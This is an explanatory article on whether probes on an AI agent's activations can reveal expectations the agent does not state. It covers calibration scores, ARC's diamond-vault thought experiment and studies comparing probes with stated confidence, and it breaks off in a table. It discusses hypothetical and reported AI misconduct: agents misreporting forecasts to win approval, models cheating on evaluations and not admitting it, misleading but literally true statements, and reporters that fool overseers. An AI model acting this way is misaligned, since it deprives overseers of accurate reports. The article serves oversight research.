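# Comparing what an AI agent says will happen with what probes read from its activations

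## What a self-forecast and a probe measure

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor, a web browser or a company's ordering system, to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Someone overseeing an agent has roughly two ways to find out what it expects its actions to lead to. They can ask for a self-forecast, which is a probability or prediction that the agent states in words about an outcome, such as whether it will succeed. They can also train a probe, which is a small classifier that turns the numbers the network computes while the agent works, called activations, into a probability for the same outcome. The two probabilities often differ. Interpreting a difference requires knowing what each probability measures, which is less obvious for the probe than it seems.

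### Why an overseer would want an agent's expectations

An agent's forecast is useful when people can't quickly check the result, as they can by running tests on a bug fix. Suppose an agent rewrites the rules a hospital uses to reorder medicines. If the change causes a shortage, it will appear weeks later, and the hospital may never trace it back to the change. The person who has to approve the new rules today can't check the outcome, but the agent has at least read the whole ordering system, so its expectation is worth having. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, call an agent's assessment of its own finished work the "default scenario when ground-truth verification is unavailable".

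Most of the experiments are unlike the hospital example because researchers need to know what happened before they can score a forecast. They use tasks with results that are quick to get and easy to check, such as whether code passes its tests or an answer matches the key. A method that recovers expected success on a coding task may or may not recover an expected shortage next month.

An agent asked what it will do may not know, may be overconfident, or may leave something out. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published tests in which it put five leading models through 475 runs each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Help Net Security reported in *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) that when the testers asked, the models named their wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI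 does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone. But the testers were asking about what a model had already done, which ought to be easier to answer than questions about the future.

An overseer also cannot count on finding the answer in the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models are getting harder to oversee. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solving, with no written working, mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed problems that take about 6 minutes. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect written reasoning to become a weaker basis for monitoring as models scale (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

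### Asking the agent

Asking a model whether it will know an answer goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study from the AI company Anthropic by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues. They took one measurement before the model answered and another afterward.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" measures a model's confidence both after and before it answers a question. For the measurement after, the model is given the question with an answer it proposed and asked whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". The probability it puts on "(A)" is called P(True). The measurement before is P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer the question correctly. The training labels for P(IK) came from having the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the question went into the training data 20 times as known and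 10 times as unknown.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) tested a plain-language version of P(IK), asking the model "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and training it to reply in steps of ten percent. Early experiments showed no major gains, so the paper instead used an extra network output for the number and fine-tuned the whole model along with it. The resulting P(IK) is therefore neither a self-forecast in words nor a probe on an unchanged model, although later work cites it as a precursor to both.

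Kaddour and colleagues carried the idea over to agents. Their quantity is P(IS), "I succeed":

P(IS) = P(the agent succeeds at task t | I)

where I is whatever information the forecaster has at the moment of asking. They asked at three stages of a coding task. Before the work, the forecaster saw the task description and could read the code but not run or change it. During the work, it saw the attempt so far, at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the steps. After the work, it reviewed the finished change. In one variant of the review the prompt told it to hunt for bugs before giving a number. One task in the set required exposing a dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before any code existed the forecast was 45 percent, with a note that the main risk was not knowing the exact name of the setting. A reviewer that saw the finished and plausible-looking change gave 82 percent. The change failed.

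The forecaster in these experiments is a separate instance of the same model, not the agent that did the work, so "self-forecast" is a slightly loose term for its prediction. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the working agent itself. They interrupted it after every tool call, up to 70 per task, to ask how likely it was to succeed in the end, and asked once more after it had submitted. They also found that asking beforehand can fail on short tasks, because a model that reasons before it replies can solve the task in its hidden reasoning and then report on the solution instead of forecasting. They therefore set the reasoning budget to zero for short tasks.

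Timing matters when comparing a self-forecast with a probe, because a number taken before the work measures something different from one taken after it, even if both are called "confidence".

### Reading the activations

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of usually a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer recomputes it using the tokens that came before. The vectors that the layers produce are called activations. Each one carries a good deal of information about the text up to that point, though its individual entries may not mean anything to a human reader.

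A linear probe takes a weighted sum of such a vector and turns it into a probability. Building one goes like this:

1. Collect runs. A run is one complete attempt by the agent at one task. At a fixed point in each run, for instance the last token before the agent starts to answer, save the activation vector h from one layer.
2. Label each run by its outcome: y = 1 if the agent succeeded, y = 0 if it failed.
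3. Fit a weight for every entry of h, plus one constant b, in the formula p = sigmoid(w·h + b). Here w·h means that each entry is multiplied by its weight and the products added up. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that a total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The fitting procedure looks for the w and b that make the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] small. That expression is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. A penalty on large weights keeps the probe from memorising its training runs, which thousands of weights would otherwise allow.
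4. Repeat for other layers, other token positions and other penalties, and keep the combination that does best on a separate set of validation tasks.
5. Test that one probe, once, on tasks that played no part in steps 3 and 4.

Training changes only w and b; the model stays frozen. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, follow nearly this procedure on mathematics and coding questions, taking the activations before the model starts its answer. They try every layer, several token positions at the end of the prompt and eight penalty strengths, and they leave out b. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, they run each question 50 times on the smaller models and 5 times on the larger one. They can then define success as a single attempt being right, the most common of five answers being right, or at least one of five being right. Each definition gives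 a different probe, and the question "will you succeed?" is too vague to determine which one a self-forecast should match.

The test in step 5 has to use new tasks, because new runs of old tasks share their text with the training data, and a probe can do well by recognising the task. Even with new tasks, a single probe score can combine easy tasks with hard ones, so some agent studies also compare successes and failures within the same task. Predicting success on new kinds of task is harder still. Kadavath and colleagues trained the P(IK) classifier only on trivia questions. It scored 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.606 on a passage-completion task, on a scale (AUROC, defined below) where 0.5 is guessing.

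### The labels are what happened

None of those five steps involves what the agent expects. The labels record successes and failures, and the probe picks up anything in the activations that correlates with success. A physiotherapist can often tell from a patient's gait that a fall is likely, even when the patient doesn't expect to fall. Similarly, an accurate probe may show only that the outcome is predictable from the activations.

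To test how much a probe could get from the surface of the question, Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a second predictor only on the question's word frequencies. On competition mathematics, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.25 to 0.47 with the models' actual success rates, depending on the model, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the linear probes. The probes had a real advantage, but a fair part of the signal was available from the text alone. For one small general-purpose model, the number of words in the question separated successes from failures better than the linear probe did (AUROC 0.73 against 0.68).

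Probes on the same kind of activations could also predict how hard human students had found each problem, with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, well above any result for the models' own success. The activations evidently hold a lot of information about a problem other than a forecast of the model's own performance.

Kadavath and colleagues worried in a footnote that their classifier might be learning how hard a question is in general, rather than whether this particular model knows the answer. They compared two models of similar ability but different training data and found that each was slightly better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's. Similarly, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their probes predict a model's failures better than human difficulty ratings do. Both findings support the view that activations carry information specific to the model. They do not show that the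 model uses this information as an expectation, so the claim by Lugoloobi and colleagues that models "internally encode estimates of their own success" goes further than their experiment shows. Partly for this reason, some researchers look for beliefs in activations without using outcome labels.

### Said, read, happened, acted on

The agent's stated forecast, the probe's estimate, the outcome and the agent's behavior are four different things. In the hospital example, the agent might state a 10 percent chance of a shortage, while a probe might give 40 percent. The shortage then either happens or doesn't. If the agent places an extra order for antibiotics just before the new rules take effect, it is acting as though a shortage were a real possibility, whatever forecast it stated.

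An experimenter can measure this last kind of behaviour by attaching stakes to a choice. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts for coding tasks, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They picked the tasks so that each model could solve about half. A model that cares only about expected money should accept whenever it thinks its chance of success is above 50 percent. The models' choices roughly fit the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were higher than their actual success rates.

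After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 began accepting only about half of the contracts, though its stated probabilities fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. But the model would make the same choices if the expectation it acted on had dropped further than the one it stated, and we can't tell from the contracts alone which explanation is right.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that the confidence models stated in words was only loosely related to a confidence score computed from their answer probabilities, with a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4. Both measures helped predict when a model would decline to answer.

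A probe does not directly measure the quantity the agent acts on. When its reading differs from the self-forecast, the agent may be hiding something, the probe may be inaccurate, or the two numbers may estimate different things.

### Scoring a forecaster

A good probability forecaster is calibrated and discriminates well, but it can do either without the other. It is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the cases it rates at 70 percent succeed. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to successes than to failures.

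| Case | Outcome | Probe reading | Self-forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | success | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | failure | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 4 | success | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 5 | failure | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 6 | failure | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, with each group weighted by its size. Here, cases 1 to 3 form one group and cases 4 to 6 form another. Two thirds of the first group succeeded, and one third of the second. The probe's readings average 0.70 and 0.30, so its gap is 0.033 in each group and its ECE is 0.033. The self-forecasts average 0.90 and 0.75, so their gaps are 0.233 and 0.417 and their ECE is 0.325.

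The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better. The probe's score is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04)/6 = 0.163. The same calculation gives 0.305 for the self-forecasts. Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25, so by this measure these self-forecasts are worse than an uninformed guess.

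AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Three successes and three failures make nine pairs. The probe ranks eight of them correctly. The exception is cases 3 and 4, where the failure has the higher score. The self-forecasts put the cases in the same order, so they also rank eight of the nine pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.89. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves AUROC the same but can change ECE and the Brier score a great deal.

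ECE also depends on how the cases are grouped. The probe's ECE would be 0 with all six cases in one group and 0.37 with each case in its own group. Real studies typically use ten groups and hundreds or thousands of predictions. A low ECE means little by itself, because a forecaster who always states the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two cases apart. Kaddour and colleagues came close to this when they rescaled one model's after-the-work forecasts to fit the observed outcomes. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC of those forecasts was 0.58, not far above guessing.

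*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) contains a close counterpart to the invented table. It compares the stated confidence of a model trained to answer questions about world events with a probe for whether each answer would prove correct. The AUROCs were practically equal, at 0.756 for the stated confidence and 0.758 for the probe, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. Although the questions concern real events, both the stated confidence and the probe predict whether an answer is correct, not what effect an action will have.

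The agent's forecasts and the probe's readings rank the cases in the table identically, and anyone with a record of past outcomes could map one scale onto the other. The gap in case 6, where the agent says 70 percent and the probe reads 20, therefore need not mean that the agent is concealing its doubts. The comparison also slightly favors the probe, because fitting it to outcomes builds in information about how often the agent succeeds, whereas the agent usually has to state its number without that record. In one result from Sarfati and colleagues, the stated confidence got similar help. They took a model trained to state calibrated confidence and further rescaled its statements on competition mathematics. The rescaled statements had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143, although the probe was still better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

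## What theory says a disagreement could mean

Rescaling can close a gap between the agent's numbers and the probe's only if both rank cases in the same order and someone has the record of outcomes that rescaling needs. Otherwise, such as when the agent rates one change as safer than another and the probe gives the opposite ranking, an overseer has to reason about what each number tracks. Much of the relevant theory comes from a 2021 report on AI safety and from philosophers' work on what would count as a belief in a language model.

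### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that the camera would show next. The AI then carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. But a predictor that correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show must have represented the tampering internally, so the network contains the information that people want but can't get from the footage.

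Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can't label the right answers for plans they don't understand, so they train the reporter on simple plans, where they are confident about what happened, and hope it stays accurate on complicated ones. An overseer relies on the same hope when training a probe on consequences people can check and then applying it to consequences they can't.

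The simple plans could produce either of two very different reporters. A "direct translator" computes some function T(s) of the predictor's internal state s, which puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". A "human simulator" computes H(v, a), which is what a person would conclude from the predicted footage v and the actions a, and ignores everything else in s. The person's conclusion was correct on every training case, so T(s) = H(v, a) and both reporters have the same training loss. If people got a few labels wrong, the human simulator fits better, because it reproduces their mistakes. The two reporters give different answers when a theft leaves no trace on camera.

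Similarly, a probe trained on whether an agent's code changes passed their tests might track either "this change works" or "this change will pass". In the hospital example, a probe might track either "no shortage" or "nobody will report a shortage". Recorded outcomes are better labels than people's opinions, but only to the extent that the record is complete.

Much of the report describes attempts to rule out the human simulator and how each could fail. In one, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the operator exploits one of 100 software flaws, and the watchers don't think of it. A reporter that imitates the watchers answers wrongly. A reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws, answers correctly but will still miss a plan that exploits an effect in the memory chips that no human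 knows about. Another attempt favours simple reporters, on the theory that translating the predictor's representation takes less machinery than simulating a person. That works only while the predictor represents the world in roughly human terms. As its representation grows larger and stranger, translating it takes more machinery, but simulating the person does not.

The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for proposals, and its *ELK prize results* gave an honourable mention to one that uses pairs of worlds with identical footage. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters that respond to the difference. This is a good test where people can run it, but they have to build the pairs and know which world is which, so it covers only deceptions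 that people can construct.

The argument shows that a readout could go wrong in this way, but not how often one would. ARC deliberately works with worst cases, so a training method fails if any coherent scenario breaks it, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. They also consider only clear-cut questions. A counterexample counts only if the model understands the question and gives an unambiguously wrong answer that it knows is wrong. That standard is much easier to meet for "Is the diamond in the room?" than for "Is this software change safe?"

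### When a probe reading would count as a belief

In its argument, ARC assumes that the predictor knows about the tampering. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even if language models have beliefs, existing probes are unlikely to measure them.

One of Levinstein and Herrmann's objections is that a truth probe may learn a property other than truth. Training one requires statements whose truth nobody disputes, and on such statements many other properties coincide with truth, such as "commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" and "true and contains no negation". They rebuilt a published method on the model LLaMA 30B, training probes on plain statements about animals, cities and other subjects. The probes were 81 to 83 percent accurate on scientific facts they had not seen, but only 37 to 41 percent accurate, worse than chance,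 on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions only to between 53 and 60 percent. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated examples would probably fix this problem, but they doubt that anyone could remove every property that coincides with truth and still have statements that people can label.

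Their other objection is that the probabilities from a probe fitted to outcomes can use a model's information without reporting the model's opinion. In much the same way, someone could forecast share prices very well by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster would rely entirely on the uncle's information while stating the opposite of his opinion.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

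Accuracy means that what researchers decode from the model's state is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It is required because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims about future world events from accuracy tests because no one can label them yet. Researchers studying agents can often label a prediction by waiting for the outcome, such as a failed test, but they can't do this for a loss that nobody discovers.

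Coherence means that the readings obey the rules of probability and don't depend on phrasing. The readings for "all the data will survive" and "some data will not survive" should add up to 1. Researchers can check this without knowing the outcome, which is a real advantage, but too many things pass. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, for any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x or not P) = 1.

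If x is "all the data survive" and P is "nobody complains", a probe that tracks "all the data survive and nobody complains" passes the check perfectly. Self-forecasts may fail it, since *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research suggesting that models cannot report credences that satisfy basic axioms of probability. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues ask in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) whether norms of coherence apply to language models at all.

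Uniformity means that the same way of decoding works across subjects. An overseer needs this to trust a probe on consequences unlike those in its training data. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth piecemeal would in a sense have beliefs, but nobody could read them in a new domain. Herrmann and Levinstein also mention weak evidence against uniformity. Other researchers found that the direction in activation space separating true from false seemed to differ between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities.

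Use means that the model relies on the state when it decides what to output. The forecaster's numbers fail this condition as a measure of the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares based on his own predictions. Researchers can test for use by altering the state. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, they push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and see whether the model starts recommending a newspaper for the rain. It is hard to know what change to expect, because an agent can use true beliefs to inform or to mislead. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on the agent's goals, which have not been measured either.

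Some researchers hold that a system can have a belief without an internal state that represents it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. For example, a chess program's search might often produce discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another, although no part of the program represents the idea of a discovered attack. An agent's expectation could likewise be evident in its behaviour but missing from any direction that a linear probe could find. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) considers both approaches and concludes that language models have robust internal representations, but leaves open whether they have robust dispositions to act.

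Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the behavioural approach. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. From some of the answers they inferred a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. This worked well for the most capable models. For the best of them, one stated probability achieved over 90 percent of the predictive performance of the number inferred from all the other answers.

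On the behavioural view, a plain self-forecast from a capable model may already be close to what the model expects, so when a probe disagrees, the probe reading needs explaining, not the forecast. But the study's prompts gave the models no particular reason to mislead anyone, and a model whose decisions matched its false statements would have looked equally coherent. The study also covers one-off decisions, which are very different from an agent's hours of work on a task.

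### Three explanations of one gap

Suppose a coding agent is about to merge two customer tables in a company's database. The overseer asks how likely the merge is to avoid data loss, and the agent says 85 percent. A probe on the agent's activations gives 40 percent. What follows about this hypothetical case is reasoning rather than empirical findings.

The agent may be misreporting. Its training may have rewarded finishing tasks, reporting 40 percent would stop the change, and the overseer has no way to check the report. This explanation is most plausible if the agent also acts on the lower number, for instance by copying both tables to a private folder before the merge without mentioning it. Smith and colleagues regard actions that contradict an assertion as the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent, and they note that a coding agent has more opportunities to take such actions than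 a chatbot. Even so, copying the tables proves little, because a careful engineer would make a backup at 85 percent too.

The gap alone proves even less. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) labels one type of disagreement "deception" but adds that believing one thing and saying another is not sufficient for it. Smith and colleagues explain that the model would also have to be acting on what someone else will believe. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude, whereas a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, with no idea of what its owner believes. An agent that says 85 percent because training left it with a confident manner is more like the dog. It might also be playing the part of a confident engineer because the prompt describes one, or the prompt might have changed what it expects. When Smith and colleagues told Google's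 model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was so hard to talk out of this that they thought its belief about itself had really changed.

An agent can also mislead without stating a falsehood. For example, it might give an honest estimate of an 85 percent chance that no records will be lost during the merge, while expecting the overseer to assume that the estimate also covers the following month. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some open models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false, which is a problem for any detector that looks for falsehood.

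Alternatively, the agent may mean what it says, and the probe may be measuring something other than the agent's belief. Most past changes that removed a column from a table may have lost data. This change also removes a column, but only after copying its contents elsewhere, and the probe may be responding to little more than the removal. If the probe's labels came from reviewers' verdicts, it may work like ARC's human simulator, and 40 percent would be the chance that a reviewer finds nothing wrong. It is also possible, as in the uncle's case, that the agent sincerely expects an 85 percent chance of success while changes like this one succeed 40 percent of the time. The probe would then predict what happens to the database better than the agent does, but its reading would not be evidence that the agent is hiding anything.

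It is also possible that both numbers are right, because "no data loss" can mean several things. A record might count as lost as soon as the merge deletes it, or only if nobody can restore it. The period might be the merge itself or the month after. The agent may or may not count on repairing its own mistakes. Suppose the merge runs cleanly with probability 0.5, and that when it doesn't, the agent notices and restores everything with probability 0.7. Counting its own repairs, the agent correctly arrives at

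0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

Now suppose the probe's training labels came from changes that nobody repaired, and counted any loss within a month. Even after a clean merge there is a 20 percent chance that an old nightly job deletes records it no longer recognises. The correct reading is then

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

An honest agent and an accurate probe are now 45 points apart.

The sampling method can also cause a gap. The 40 percent might describe all the merge scripts the agent could have written for this request, while the 85 percent describes the one it did write. The forecast is a sample too. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had produced. An overseer would want to know whether the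 agent says 85 percent every time before trying to explain a 45-point gap.

There may be no fact about which reading of the question the agent had in mind. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether the agent was counting its own repairs before anyone asked. ARC's argument and the accuracy condition help little here, because both set ambiguous questions aside.

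### Predictions that could separate them

An overseer could change three things, one at a time. To change the incentive, the overseer tells the agent that another team has already decided whether to merge, so its forecast affects nothing. To change the training data, a researcher refits the probe on a wider variety of database changes, with the same definition of loss. To change the wording, the overseer asks the agent exactly what the probe's labels indicate, which here is whether every record will survive for a month if nobody repairs anything. The predictions in the table are derived from the explanations, not from experiments.

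| Explanation | Remove the incentive | Refit the probe on more varied data | Ask exactly what the labels record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreports to win approval | Self-forecast falls towards 40% | Probe reading stays near 40% | Self-forecast stays near 85% |
| The probe tracks a feature that happened to go with data loss | Self-forecast stays near 85% | Probe reading moves away from 40% | Self-forecast stays near 85% |
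| The question has more than one meaning | Self-forecast stays near 85% | Probe reading stays near 40% | Self-forecast falls towards 40% |

If the question has more than one meaning, relabelling the probe's training cases should also close the gap. Labels based only on the merge itself, without counting repaired losses, should raise the probe's reading towards 85 percent.

In practice, a forecast that stays at 85 percent after the agent is told that the forecast affects nothing doesn't show that the agent is reporting what it believes. The agent might not believe what it was told, or training might have left it with a confident manner that doesn't depend on incentives. The new instruction also changes the activations, so the overseer has to take the probe reading again.

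It would be better to give the agent a positive reason to be candid, and with people there is a standard way to do it. Someone who thinks the probability is p and states r has an expected Brier score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when r = p. Paying people more for lower scores therefore makes honesty their best policy, at least if they care only about expected money. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works on language models, which can't actually receive the payment and might not care about it if they could.

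A precise question removes both the ambiguity and the chance to give a misleading answer that is literally true. A drop in the forecast from 85 to 40 percent could therefore mean either that an honest agent had understood the vague question differently or that the agent was exploiting the vagueness. Testing both wordings with and without approval at stake would help distinguish the two. The precise wording should lower an honest agent's forecast by about the same amount in either case, but it should affect an agent that exploits the vagueness mainly when approval is at stake.

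Sincere overconfidence and habitual misreporting are the hardest pair to separate. If the agent is wrong about database changes in general, an accurate probe will still give 40 percent after training on more varied data, and the agent will still say 85 percent under a new incentive or a new wording. An agent that understates risks out of habit would produce the same results. The two explanations differ in whether anything in the agent uses the lower number, which is the condition of use, the hardest of the four to test.

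A gap can also have several causes at once. In the database case, asking the precise question might lower the agent's answer from 85 to 70 percent, better training data might raise the probe's reading from 40 to 60 percent, and removing the incentive to misreport might close the remaining ten points. An overseer who only removed the incentive would see a small effect and might wrongly conclude that misreporting played no part.

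These tests start from a disagreement, but the failure that worried ARC may not produce one. Suppose the merge corrupts records in a way no reviewer would notice, and the agent expects this but still says 85 percent. A probe that had learned to predict reviewers' verdicts could also read 85 percent.

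## Comparisons on questions whose answers are known

When the outcome is known, a researcher can check whether the model's own forecast or the probe reading came closer to it. Most direct comparisons therefore use quiz, science and mathematics questions, or questions about news events whose outcomes are known. These tests leave out much of what makes an agent hard to oversee. The model takes no action in the world, it has no obvious reason to mislead anyone, and the outcome is only whether its answer is right. The results apply only by analogy to an agent's forecast of a medicine shortage or a data loss.

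### Three kinds of disagreement in two small models

By 2023 several studies had found that probes were slightly more accurate on factual questions than the models' own answers, and some researchers took this to mean that models "lie". Liu and colleagues compared the two on individual questions. They used two early language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three sets of questions, each reduced to a choice between two answers. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions derived from web searches, SciQ of science exam questions, and CREAK of true and false factual claims.

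One reading came from querying the model, which means taking the probability it assigned to each answer as the next piece of text. The model doesn't state this number in words, so it isn't strictly a self-forecast, but it serves the same purpose in the comparison. The other reading came from a linear probe on the final layer, trained on question-and-answer pairs marked correct or incorrect. In the paper's example, the question is whether the musician Sting is a police officer. The model assigns "yes" a probability of 70 percent, while the probe gives that answer a 10 percent chance of being correct.

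| Questions and model | Query, % correct | Probe, % correct | Both combined, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe did better in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 20.6 points. If the models were hiding what they knew, the probe should be confidently right and the query confidently wrong on some questions. Liu and colleagues call this pattern "deception", in quotation marks. They distinguish it from "confabulation", where the query is confidently wrong but the probe is unsure, and from "heterogeneity", where each method does well on questions the other is unsure about.

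Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, and on both sets the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and it also had many cases where the probe was confidently wrong instead. The queries on CREAK did no better than chance, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the results. So the confident contradictions appeared mainly where the prompt worked poorly, which fits a badly posed question at least as well as it fits concealment.

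The probe had also trained on many labelled examples from each set, while the model answered without any. Stephen Casper, presenting the work for Liu and colleagues, attributed most of the probe's lead to this difference, which left the probe much better calibrated. When the team trained GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs and then queried it, its answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 points on BoolQ. Casper also mentioned an unpublished check in which the trained model beat a probe that needs no labels. A probe can therefore beat a model's answers without the model concealing anything, though these results don't show what the original GPT2-XL could have said, because training can teach a model new things.

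The table's last column shows results for a weighted average of the two probabilities, with the weight chosen on 500 spare questions. For GPT-J on SciQ, the average scored almost two points higher than the probe alone. The query must therefore have contained some information that the probe missed, and not just a distorted copy of what the probe recovered.

### A forecasting model and its probes

The fullest recent comparison comes from Sarfati and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Eternis, which develops forecasting models. They mainly study Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B trained further on forecasting. One test question is where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have his first court hearing. The model usually gets about five news articles with each question. It reasons in writing, answers in a few words and gives a probability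 that its answer will prove correct.

The prompt tells the model that the Brier rule, which rewards honest probabilities, will score that probability. The model is still overconfident, with an average stated confidence of about 50 percent when about 37 percent of its answers are right. When Sarfati and colleagues made the sampling more random, the model's answers became less consistent, and the share that agreed with the most common answer fell from 66 to 30 percent, but its stated confidence stayed near 50 percent.

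Their probes use the activations from many tokens instead of one, a step known as pooling. Write X for the table of activations, with one row for each of N tokens. The simplest method averages the rows. A second takes a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve more weight. The third, a covariance probe, computes

(1/N) (XL)ᵀ(XR),

where L and R are learned tables that each reduce a token's activations to 64 numbers. Every entry in the result is an average, over all tokens, of one of the first 64 numbers multiplied by one of the second 64. It therefore records which features tend to be strong together, which a plain average loses. A final weighted sum turns the entries into a probability.

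The team trained probes on each of the model's 36 layers, with all three pooling methods and at seven points in the reasoning, and picked a covariance probe on layer 21 that covers the entire reasoning. They seem to have chosen it based on results from the same 302 questions they then used for the comparison, which would make the probe look slightly better than it is.

This probe matched stated confidence on AUROC and had less than half the ECE (0.044 against 0.093). The model was nearly calibrated when it stated confidence below 50 percent, but overconfident above that. When it stated 93 percent, it was right 70 percent of the time, and when it stated 75 percent, it was right 44 percent of the time.

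An overseer could correct much of that without access to activations, using a table that converts 93 to 70 and 75 to 44. For this model, the gap between the two readings is therefore mainly a difference of scale. Equal AUROCs don't quite prove that the two readings contain the same information, because they could be ranking different pairs of cases wrongly. A weighted average like the one Liu and colleagues built would help to settle that. If it ranked cases better than either reading alone, each reading would have to contain information the other lacked.

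Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The results from the forecasting model give this conclusion only limited support. The probe separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the model's own statements did. It also learned its calibrated scale from recorded outcomes during training, so it could be calibrated even if the model had no calibrated estimate anywhere inside it.

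Their results on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, support the conclusion better. They trained the probes on 11,835 attempts at forecasting questions without changing the models, and used separate validation questions to choose among the probes.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
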